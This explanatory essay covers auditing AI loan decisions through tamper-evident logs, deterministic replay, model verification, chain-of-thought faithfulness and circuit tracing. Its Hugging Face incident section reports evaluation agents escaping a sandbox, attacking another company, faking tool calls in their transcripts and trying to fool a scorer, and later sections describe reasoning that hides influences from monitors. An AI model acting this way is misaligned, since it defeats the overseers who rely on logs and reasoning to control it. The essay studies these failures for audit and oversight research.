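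A toy hash function is easy to follow by hand. Each record gets a number, and its hash is the last two digits of the sum of that number and seven times the previous hash. The numbers for the second and third records are arbitrary codes.

| Record | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting value | | | 10 |
| 1. Application, debt ratio 45% | 45 | 7 × 10 + 45 = 115 | 15 |
| 2. Model answers "refuse" | 21 | 7 × 15 + 21 = 126 | 26 |
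| 3. Loan officer signs the refusal | 30 | 7 × 26 + 30 = 212 | 12 |

Suppose an employee later changes the debt ratio in record 1 to 52% to make the refusal look safer. An auditor who redoes the first sum gets 122, which gives a hash of 22, but the log has 15. The employee could replace the 15 with 22, but then the second sum comes to 175, which gives a hash of 75 instead of the 26 in the log. If the employee replaces that too, the third hash comes out as 55 instead of 12, so hiding the edit would require rewriting every later hash as well.

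Nothing in the chain prevents the employee from doing that. The library by Ojewale and colleagues uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that gives 256-bit values, and starts each chain from the fixed word "GENESIS". Both are public, so anyone who can write to the file can rebuild the whole chain. The library's checker replays the chain and reports the first mismatch, but a rebuilt chain would have none. To catch the forgery, somebody outside the lender must hold the old final hash, 12. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that operators lodge evidence with an external timestamping service or have each writer sign entries with a cryptographic key. A signature stops an employee who lacks the key, but a lender that holds its own keys could still rebuild the chain and sign it again.

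An auditor can also easily miss a deletion at the end of the log. If the employee removes record 3, the remaining two records form a valid chain ending in 26. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but it can rule out truncation only if the auditor knows from another source where the trail should end.

None of these protections can detect a dishonest first entry. If the employee types 52% on the day of the application, the chain runs 22, 75, 55 and passes every later check, including one against a final hash that a regulator has held from the start. An anchored chain proves only that the record has not changed since it was anchored. Exposing the false entry requires a source the lender doesn't control, such as the applicant's own copy of the form or the credit agency's file.

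### Why a replay can give a different answer

A rerun may not match the original run even if the log is honest and complete. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can change a total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

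Thinking Machines, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that a language model's output can differ between runs on the same input mainly because the load on the server varies. Engineers used to blame graphics processors, which add many numbers in parallel threads that can finish in a different order each run. But the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a single pass through a language model usually contains no addition whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

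To save time, a server processes several people's requests together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how many requests are waiting. According to *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) by LMSYS, the group behind the serving program SGLang, the batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks. Because different blocks round differently, the applicant's logits depend very slightly on how many other people were using the server at that moment.

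With a gap of 1.4 between the two logits, this would almost never change the answer. It could change it for an applicant whose two logits are nearly equal, and she is the person most likely to contest the result. Longer outputs are more likely to differ between runs because each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change the rest of the text. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

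The remedy is to rewrite the low-level routines, called kernels, so that they split their sums the same way at any batch size. Thinking Machines published such kernels and used them to get deterministic output from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. LMSYS has built on that work in SGLang. Morph reports that every run matched with these kernels, at an overhead of about 34%. That figure is only a rough guide, because Morph sells a code-editing model and is citing other people's measurements.

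If that estimate is about right, a service that answers millions of chat messages has a strong reason to refuse, while a lender whose model returns one word per application would hardly notice. The lender could also take the cheaper option of processing each application in a batch of one and accepting that the chip sits partly idle. Neither approach removes differences caused by a new type of chip or a new version of a numerical library, so the log should record the chip type and library version.

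### Confirming which model ran

A log entry that names the model shows only which model the operator claims to have run. To save money, a vendor could advertise one model and serve a compressed copy, with weights rounded to fewer digits, and the lender might not know.

One check is *re-execution within a tolerance*. The auditor first runs the declared model many times on different machines to measure how much harmless rounding changes the logits. In an invented example, they never move by more than 0.001, so that becomes the tolerance. The lender's log holds logits of 2.1000 and 0.7000 for the refusal, and the auditor's rerun gives 2.1004 and 0.6997, so the record passes. A compressed copy of the model might have given 1.93 and 0.81. It would still have refused the loan but failed the check. If the log contains only the word "refuse", the check shows very little, because many other models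 would refuse as well.

A longer output provides more evidence, even without stored logits. The auditor feeds the recorded text through the declared model one token at a time and checks whether the model, with the recorded seed, would have chosen each next token. Because every check starts from the recorded text, a harmless difference at one token does not affect later checks.

Each check takes about as much computation as the original run, so the auditor would normally check a random sample. If a vendor substitutes another model for 1% of outputs, and the check always detects a substitute, a sample of 300 outputs has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. Access is a larger difficulty, because the auditor needs the weights, and a vendor that keeps its model secret may insist on doing the rerun itself.

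*Trusted hardware* lets an auditor check a run without receiving the weights. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot normally read. The chip hashes the program and weights as it loads them and signs the result with a key from its manufacturer. An auditor who already knows the hash of the approved model can check the signature without rerunning anything. The chip does the same arithmetic as before, so most of the extra work is encrypting data on its way in and out. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the isolation of the memory, and researchers have extracted signing keys from earlier designs of this kind.

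A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need for that trust. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then computes a proof that weights matching the commitment produce a given output from a given input. The auditor can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the weights. But producing the proof takes many times more computing than running the model, and the usual methods work on whole numbers, so the vendor must first round the model's numbers. The auditor then has to make sure that the rounded model is the one that answered the applicant. A lender that has stored its inputs could limit the computing by asking for proofs only when an applicant disputes a refusal.

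All of these methods test the step from input to output. None can detect that somebody typed the wrong debt ratio.

### Agents and long chains of steps

The record becomes harder to keep when the lender uses an agent that decides which software to call next. A loan agent might fetch a credit report, ask a payroll company to confirm the applicant's income, pass both to a second agent that works out the debt ratio, and then write the refusal. The final step could replay exactly even if the debt ratio calculated earlier was wrong.

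An auditor also can't replay an agent's run by repeating every step, because the payroll company's answer may have changed and a second run might send the applicant a second letter. The auditor has to give the model the stored replies instead, so the log must contain them in full.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out priorities for AI safety research agreed by researchers, companies and governments in May 2026. It has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, whose third principle, auditability, is that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. Developers should build agents to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering and connect them to alerts. When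 several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their separate logs consistent.

Bengio and colleagues see regulators converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. That seems to overstate Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires automatic logs but does not mention tampering. One item on the developers' list is to record how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions, which a log alone cannot do. A log can show that the credit report was in the input, but its only evidence of the report's influence is the agent's written reasoning, which may not be faithful.

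The payroll company will probably not open its systems to the lender's auditor. For such cases, Ojewale and colleagues suggest *signed pointers*. Each organisation publishes a signed reference to an entry in its own log, with a hash and a few harmless fields such as a version number. The auditor can then confirm that the lender's and the payroll company's entries belong to the same event, without seeing the rest of either company's records. If the dispute is about the applicant's income, though, somebody still has to open the payroll entry.

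### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 was an unusually hard test of agents' records. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on the ExploitGym tasks inside a *sandbox*, an environment cut off from the internet. Agents built on two of the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies investigated. OpenAI also let two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days.

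Records from both companies settled who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report (2026), its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The overlap between the two companies' separate records was much stronger evidence than either log alone.

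Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators recovered these actions from logs on a code sandbox the agent had used. OpenAI dated the first confirmed command that an agent ran on a Hugging Face server to 16:07 UTC on 11 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a software store that the agents had turned into a message board. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 joined the attack. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated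 that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, a measure of completeness that most audits of AI systems lack.

The figure depended on OpenAI's willingness to share more. METR first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It received a further 1,196 only on a third visit. OpenAI had selected this overlapping set through a broader search for use of the message board. METR writes that the later visits substantially deepened its understanding. An auditor who stopped after the first visit would have had accurate logs, but from a skewed sample.

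Ordinary gaps in the logging also made the investigation harder. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. OpenAI judged that it lacked the time and computing to recover all of those times, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR also couldn't replay anything on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it left the investigators with only the records.

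In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had faked tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, but METR could not rule out subtler ones, since successful tampering might leave no sign. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be true only if the graders and monitors read something other than the transcripts METR received. METR guessed, however, that a grader checking the agents' methods would have read transcripts like those.

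A hash chain would not have helped here, because the false entry was the first one written. It might have helped show whether agents had altered entries on the message board. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that stored the board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the entries but could not exclude it. If someone had saved a running hash outside that system each hour, investigators could have checked the entries against it.

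The investigators also disagreed about why the agents broke in. Hugging Face, working from the agents' actions, believed they wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack similarly. METR, which relied heavily on the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had already decided that their tasks were impossible. The break-in is consistent with either motive, so a log of actions alone would probably not have shown which one the agents had.

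There was also too much text for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR reports that these agents made errors it did not notice for some time, and it cannot rule out that they misled it. An audit requirement covering every output of a busy system would face the same problem of volume.

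The records contain one earlier warning, from 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The ledger that Ojewale and colleagues propose would record who was responsible for such a decision and their stated reason, so a later reviewer could judge whether the reason was sound.

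### A replay without a reason

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a ledger gives "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation", because it verifies a sequence of events without showing that one event caused another.

Suppose the lender stores every entry in the table, a regulator holds the final hash, the software is deterministic, and trusted hardware confirms the model. The auditor reruns the application and gets "refuse", with logits of 2.1 and 0.7 that match the record to the last digit. She now knows that the refusal is genuine and that nobody has altered the file since, but not why the model refused. If the model used the postcode, it used it again in the same way during the rerun, which makes this no easier to see.

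## The model's written reasoning as a trace

Many models now produce something that looks like the reason that a replay leaves out. A *reasoning model* is a language model that its developer has trained to write a passage of text before it answers. Researchers call this passage a chain of thought. Suppose the lender switches to such a model, and the refused application produces this invented passage:

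> The debt ratio is 45%, above the policy limit of 40%. The applicant has two late payments on file. Six years in one job counts in the applicant's favour but does not outweigh these. The address is not relevant. The decision is to refuse the application.

An auditor could read this in ten seconds. It is in plain language, applies a rule to a figure in the file, and addresses the forbidden postcode. The lender can store it with the rest of the run at almost no cost.

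Written reasoning is also part of the computation, unlike a reason the lender requests afterwards. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, and the model has only a fixed number of layers to compute each one. If a calculation needs more steps than that, the model has to spread it over several tokens and write down intermediate results. If an applicant had twelve debts, the model might add them up in the text and then use the written total to compute the ratio, just as the scorecard uses its running-total column.

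But the application stays in the input, so the model computes the word "refuse" from the whole application as well as from the reasoning. The postcode can therefore affect the answer without passing through the reasoning. It can also affect the reasoning without appearing in it, for example by making the model more likely to emphasize the late payments than the six years of steady work.

An auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the answer depended on the text and that the text names everything that shaped the answer. For example, a model could be unable to add up twelve debts without the text, yet a postcode the text doesn't mention could still change the decision. Researchers test whether the answer depends on the text by cutting the text short or corrupting it, and they test whether the text leaves something out by planting a hint or changing an input.

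### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint towards a particular answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In the loan example, the hint could be an extra line in the file saying "A senior underwriter thinks this should be a refusal." If the model approves the loan without the line and refuses it with the line, and its reasoning covers only debt and employment both times, then the reasoning omits what changed the decision, unless the change came from random sampling.

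Turpin and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2023, before reasoning models were common. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biases to the prompts, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The biases systematically shifted the models' answers, and the models' explanations never mentioned them.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the test to models trained to reason. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor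 cannot assume that a long explanation is complete.

Young then repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint was the user's own opinion, the average rate was 53.9%. That kind of hint matters for lending because a loan officer might type an opinion of the applicant into the prompt.

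Even the best of these models failed to mention about one in ten of the hints that influenced its answers, and these rates are uncertain. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers fell as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two auditors might therefore reach different verdicts from the same text.

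Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer. Keywords about the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the answers. Young interprets this as the models recognising the hint's influence and suppressing it in the answer. That may be right, but answers are usually shorter and leave out many things, and a keyword count also includes passages that mention a hint only to reject it. Either way, a lender that drafted its refusal letters from the final answers would lose much of what the reasoning contained.

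### Cutting and corrupting the text

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it, then checked whether the answers changed. According to Young, how much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

For the loan, an auditor could stop the model after its first sentence and force an answer. If the chance of refusal is 78% at that point and 80% after the full passage, the later sentences made almost no difference to the result. If it rises from 30% to 80%, they made a large difference. The auditor could also corrupt the text by changing "45%" to "25%" in the first sentence and letting the model continue. A switch to approval would show that the model relied on the written figure. An unchanged refusal would be ambiguous, since the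 model still has the application and may have taken the correct figure from there.

Neither result would settle the postcode question, because an answer can depend heavily on every sentence in the passage and also on something none of them mentions.

### Changing an input the text dismisses

The invented passage describes the address as irrelevant. An auditor could test this by removing the postcode and running the model again, but a reasoning model can write a different passage each time, so the auditor needs to compare rates over many runs.

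Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, give a way to do this. Let p₁ be the rate of a given answer with the input present and p₀ the rate with it removed. The share of those answers that the input must have systematically influenced is at least:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose the model refuses the applicant in 80% of 1,000 runs with the postcode and 60% of 1,000 runs without it. Then R is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%, so the postcode influenced at least a quarter of the refusals in the runs that included it. If the postcode appears as a factor in the reasoning for 2% of those refusals, the reasoning scores 0.02 / 0.25, or 0.08. It would score 1 if the postcode appeared as a factor in at least 25% of them.

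Bürger and colleagues used this method on tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's records. For each case and input, they sampled 1,000 passages per condition to estimate the rates. They also checked that the model almost never reached the same answer without written reasoning, so the text could not be a rationalisation of an answer the model already had. In the model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that passed this check. The field that records a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never named either as a factor.

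To find out how the two inputs had their effect, they took passages that the model had written without the input and kept them fixed. They then added the input to the prompt and recomputed only the answer, at the point where the model had first settled on one. This produced about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. The inputs therefore had most of their effect by changing the text the model wrote, which never named them as an influence. In the loan example, the model might write mostly about the late payments for one address and about the applicant's steady job for another.

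The method is of limited use in an audit because it gives a rate over many runs and cannot show whether the postcode influenced the particular refusal the applicant received. It also cannot show that an input had no influence, so a model that named every input as a factor would get a perfect score. The experiments took about 5,000 hours of processing on specialist chips, which is partly why they included no model with more than 31 billion parameters.

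These findings qualify a 2025 argument by Emmons and colleagues. They attributed the earlier failures to tasks that the models could do without written reasoning, and argued that the text becomes informative when a task requires it. Bürger and colleagues propose a more specific condition. They hypothesize that written reasoning will reveal a factor when handling that factor takes enough consecutive steps.

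If they are right, written reasoning suits some parts of a lending audit much better than others. Adding up twelve debts takes many steps, so the sum would probably appear in the text. Marking an applicant down for her postcode, sex, age or surname takes hardly any, so a model can use these factors, which lending rules most often forbid, without writing about them.

### Whether a monitor can use the text

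Incomplete reasoning can still help someone watching for a particular problem, as it helped METR in the Hugging Face investigation. *Monitorability* is how accurately a monitor, either a person or another model, can predict a stated property of what a system did, such as whether it used a hint or cheated on a programming task.

In mid-2025, a large group of researchers led by Tomek Korbak published a position paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. According to Gizmodo, its co-authors included several people from OpenAI, and it described this monitoring as valuable but "fragile". There was already evidence of its value, because OpenAI researchers had found that monitors reading the reasoning of advanced models caught cheating on coding tasks very reliably. Cheating on a hard coding task usually takes planning, which may be why it showed up in the text more often than a hint or a patient's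 sex did.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that neither faithfulness nor ease of monitoring guarantees the other in a model's written reasoning. In one study, they examined a 14-billion-parameter model as it looked for security flaws in code, and found a pattern in its activations linked to identifying a flaw. Removing this pattern changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random patterns changed 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the written step of identifying a flaw reflected something the model used.

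Three OpenAI models then judged the reasoning and answers, with access to the code and the correct answer. They chose the right label 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 53%. In one case, all three judges accepted a technically wrong explanation in which the model attributed a flaw to a character that marks the end of a piece of text.

In a second study, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result is not evidence that the reasoning helped. Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should state which property they tested and what material they examined, and mark each step of the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. The material could be internal states, raw reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary,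 or an explanation written for users. A lender renting a model may receive only a summary, which could omit hesitations and corrections from the original reasoning.

#### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has measured monitorability for its own models with a set of tests by Guan and colleagues. In each test, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Some tests change the first model's input, and the monitor must determine whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the monitor must identify which steps the first model took to solve a problem, or whether the first model's output has a property such as cheating. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears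 no innocent cases.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor that saw only the reasoning and one that saw both the reasoning and the actions each did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of text. A monitor that saw only the actions did better with Astra.

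OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also cautions that its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to do so, but the scores above come from tests without that instruction. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter and less informative reasoning, including more passages that were empty or nearly empty. When both models wrote longer passages, most of the gap closed.

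The gap did not close on two tests. One of them adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. But Astra's final answers in that test cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. Young had found the reverse pattern, with hints appearing more often in the reasoning than in the answers. An auditor should therefore keep both the reasoning and the final answer, since either may contain a factor the other omits.

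Astra can also do much more without any written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside analysis, found that it scored at least 98% on 10 sets of short-answer problems in this mode, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. OpenAI has no current plans to offer the mode to customers, but the result still matters for the loan, because choosing between "approve" and "refuse" is a short-answer problem. A model this capable might decide before writing anything, and its written reasoning would then have little to do with the decision.

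Anthropic's assessment of its own model Claude Opus 4.8 is more reassuring, describing the model's written reasoning as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Such reasoning would help a monitor predict what the model will do, but it may not help an auditor find the cause of a decision. For example, reasoning about an applicant's debt can correctly predict a refusal that depended on the applicant's postcode.

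### How training can empty the text

Developers train reasoning models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more common. Suppose the vendor of the loan model adds a penalty for reasoning that mentions an applicant's address. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer using the address, or by using it without mentioning it. The scoring program cannot distinguish between the two. If the address helps predict who will default, continuing to use it would score better on the main task. The penalty could therefore remove the address from the written reasoning without changing who gets a loan.

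Developers have applied this pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the scoring system in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood argues that this exposure significantly reduces confidence that the reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. It also suggests catching such errors by altering only the reasoning in a sample of runs and checking whether the score changes. An auditor could use this check too, but only with access to the developer's training system.

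A Redwood researcher believes that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and guesses that these accidents were not the main reason. He suspects that the models do not sharply separate reasoning from answers, so training that improves how the answers look also changes the reasoning. If so, training could shape the written reasoning even if the developer never scored it.

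Training that rewards only the final result does not ensure openness either. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing the answers that hints pointed to, but not for mentioning the hints. The models came to rely on the hints more, yet by Young's account they mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

Astra shows that a developer can lose monitorability even while trying to avoid this pressure. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning, and it is still investigating why the model has become better at controlling that content. It is also working on alternatives, including methods that read a model's activations directly.

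### Judging the reasons that the lender offers

These problems would matter less if an auditor only needed to judge the reasons given for a decision. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) argues for something close to this. It defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor explains and justifies its conduct to a *forum*, such as a court or regulator, that can ask questions and pass judgment. The forum judges the explanation because it cannot observe what went on inside the actor. The paper proposes treating an AI system as a stand-in for the actor, without claiming that the system is morally responsible. On this view, a rationale that a model writes after the fact is still audit evidence because it shows which considerations the model treats as good reasons.

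Their experiment supports part of this claim. They trained copies of three models on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from a Reddit-based dataset, and other copies on inverted versions of the same rules. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a secret that a user was keeping from a partner. The copies trained on inverted rules tended to justify their choices by self-interest. An auditor could therefore use written rationales to notice that training had shifted a model's general outlook, even if no single rationale was faithful.

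The argument also has some force for a single loan. When a human loan officer refuses an applicant, her employer and the regulator don't inspect her brain; they work from the reasons she gives, which they can check. If the lender's policy limit turns out to be 50%, the model's passage about a 40% limit is wrong, whatever happened inside the model. If the passage had cited the applicant's neighbourhood, the lender would have to answer for it. A written mention of a forbidden factor is useful evidence even if the text usually omits such factors.

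Its weakness is easier to see with two applicants. Suppose a second person applies with the same income, job history, debts and late payments but a different postcode, and the model approves the loan. The model might write, "The debt ratio is somewhat high, but six years of steady employment offsets this. Approve." A loan officer could defend either passage on its own, so an auditor who reviewed the reasons one file at a time would pass both. The auditor would have to compare the two files to see that identical finances led to opposite results.

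Institutions that judge people also look beyond the reasons offered. Courts hearing discrimination claims can ask whether an employer's stated reason is a pretext, often by comparing how the employer treated similar people. In lending, a plausible reason that played no part in the refusal would fail both the Court of Justice's standard and Regulation B's. Nguyen and colleagues themselves report a systematic gap between the actions their models chose and the rationales given for them.

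The case for offered reasons is stronger if the lender, rather than the model, is the actor. A person at the lender could adopt the passage as the bank's own reason, sign it, and accept that the same reason applies to every file. The passage would still be poor evidence of how the model computed its answer, but it would commit the lender to a rule that an auditor can test without inspecting the model's internals. If the lender refused one applicant for exceeding a 40% limit, it would have to explain every approval above 40%.

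## Reading representations out of a trained model

An auditor can test a signed reason against the lender's other files, but has to examine the model's activations to learn what it computed between receiving the application and outputting "refuse". The best-developed way to trace a single output through the activations is *circuit tracing*, which researchers at Anthropic published in March 2025. It produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and by how much, leading to that output. Newer methods turn activations directly into words. Both approaches need parts of the model that a person can name, but training does not label those parts.

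### Why single neurons are hard to name

Each layer of a language model has two main components. *Attention* moves information between tokens, so that the numbers representing "45%" can include information from the words "debt ratio" just before it. A *multi-layer perceptron*, or MLP, then processes the information at each token with thousands of neurons, units that each compute one number. An auditor could label a neuron that responded only to heavy debt and treat it like a row of the scorecard, but many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things.

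A leading explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and evidence, defines this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions for those features cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap, and reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

One of the survey's examples fits three features into two dimensions. Suppose a tiny model has two neurons and must represent heavy debt, late payments and an unstable job. It gives each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two. To read a feature back, a later layer measures how far the activations point in that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero.

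| True of the applicant | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Debt, late payments and job, as read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debt | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Late payments | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Unstable job | −0.50 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Heavy debt and late payments | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neuron 1 changes with every fact, so no single label fits it, yet the model recovers each fact perfectly when it occurs alone. When two occur together, the model recovers each at half strength. An applicant with all three problems looks the same as one with none. The arrangement works only if the facts seldom occur together. That holds for most pairs of topics in ordinary text, but heavy debt and late payments often appear in the same loan file.

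Superposition also shows why a failed linear decoder is only weak evidence that a feature is absent. In another of the survey's examples, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. No weighted sum explains more than half of the variation in either feature, but a decoder that also replaces negative values with zero explains about 99% if each feature is present in 1% of inputs.

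Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If a model represents two facts as perpendicular directions but spreads each equally over the same two neurons, both neurons respond to both facts. In either case, the auditor has to look for directions across many neurons.

### Finding features with sparse dictionaries

Researchers usually don't know in advance which directions to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a long list of candidate directions from the model's activations. It approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few of these directions. Its training favours accurate approximations and discourages using many directions at once. Because each direction is active on only a few tokens, a person can read the passages where it is active and guess what it stands for.

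A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the model, but a trace also needs the steps between states. A *transcoder* is a similar network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. It imitates the MLP's computation using features that a person may be able to name, so an auditor can ask which features produced which others.

### Circuit tracing, step by step

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) began by training a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. The largest versions averaged 88 active features per token for the research model, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5%,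 and 235 for Haiku, with an error of about 21.7%.

The researchers then build a *replacement model* by substituting the transcoder's imitation for every MLP and leaving attention unchanged. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. To leave out trivial cases, the researchers had selected prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. Even so, the replacement might approve a loan that the original refused, so an auditor could hardly use it to explain the refusal.

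To close the gap, they build a *local* replacement model for the one prompt under study. They run the original model, measure the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it, and add that difference back as an *error node* at every layer and token. They also freeze the attention pattern, which sets how much each token draws on each earlier token, and the normalisation divisors, which keep activations at a manageable size, at their values from the original run. With the error nodes added and these values frozen, the local replacement reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly.

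Freezing makes the next step simple. Attention and normalisation normally respond to the activations themselves, so the effect of one feature on another would keep changing. Once the researchers hold them still, the direct effect of a source *s* on a target *t* is one multiplication:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature, and w(s→t) is the fixed weight from the source feature to the target feature, summed over every direct route between them. Each product of a_s and w(s→t) is an *edge* of the graph. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature is active only if that total passes a threshold.

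Suppose the loan model has a feature that the auditor has labelled "cannot afford repayments", and that it receives three inputs on this application.

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Heavy debt" feature, activation 2.0 × weight 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The token "45" in the application | 0.4 |
| Error node | 0.6 |
| Total input | 2.0 |

The first two rows explain 1.4 of the 2.0, or 70% of this node's input. The auditor can also predict from the graph that removing the heavy-debt contribution would leave 1.0, which would switch the feature off if the threshold is 1.2. The remaining 0.6 comes from an error node, which has no inputs in the graph, so the auditor cannot trace it back to the application.

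A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, which is far too many to read. The researchers therefore prune it by estimating each node's influence on the output along every path and keeping the most influential nodes. Their default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.70, while a setting that pruned less left 236 nodes, with a score of 0.87. A lender could make its traces easier to read by making them less complete, so an audit rule would have to fix the setting or require the lender to disclose it.

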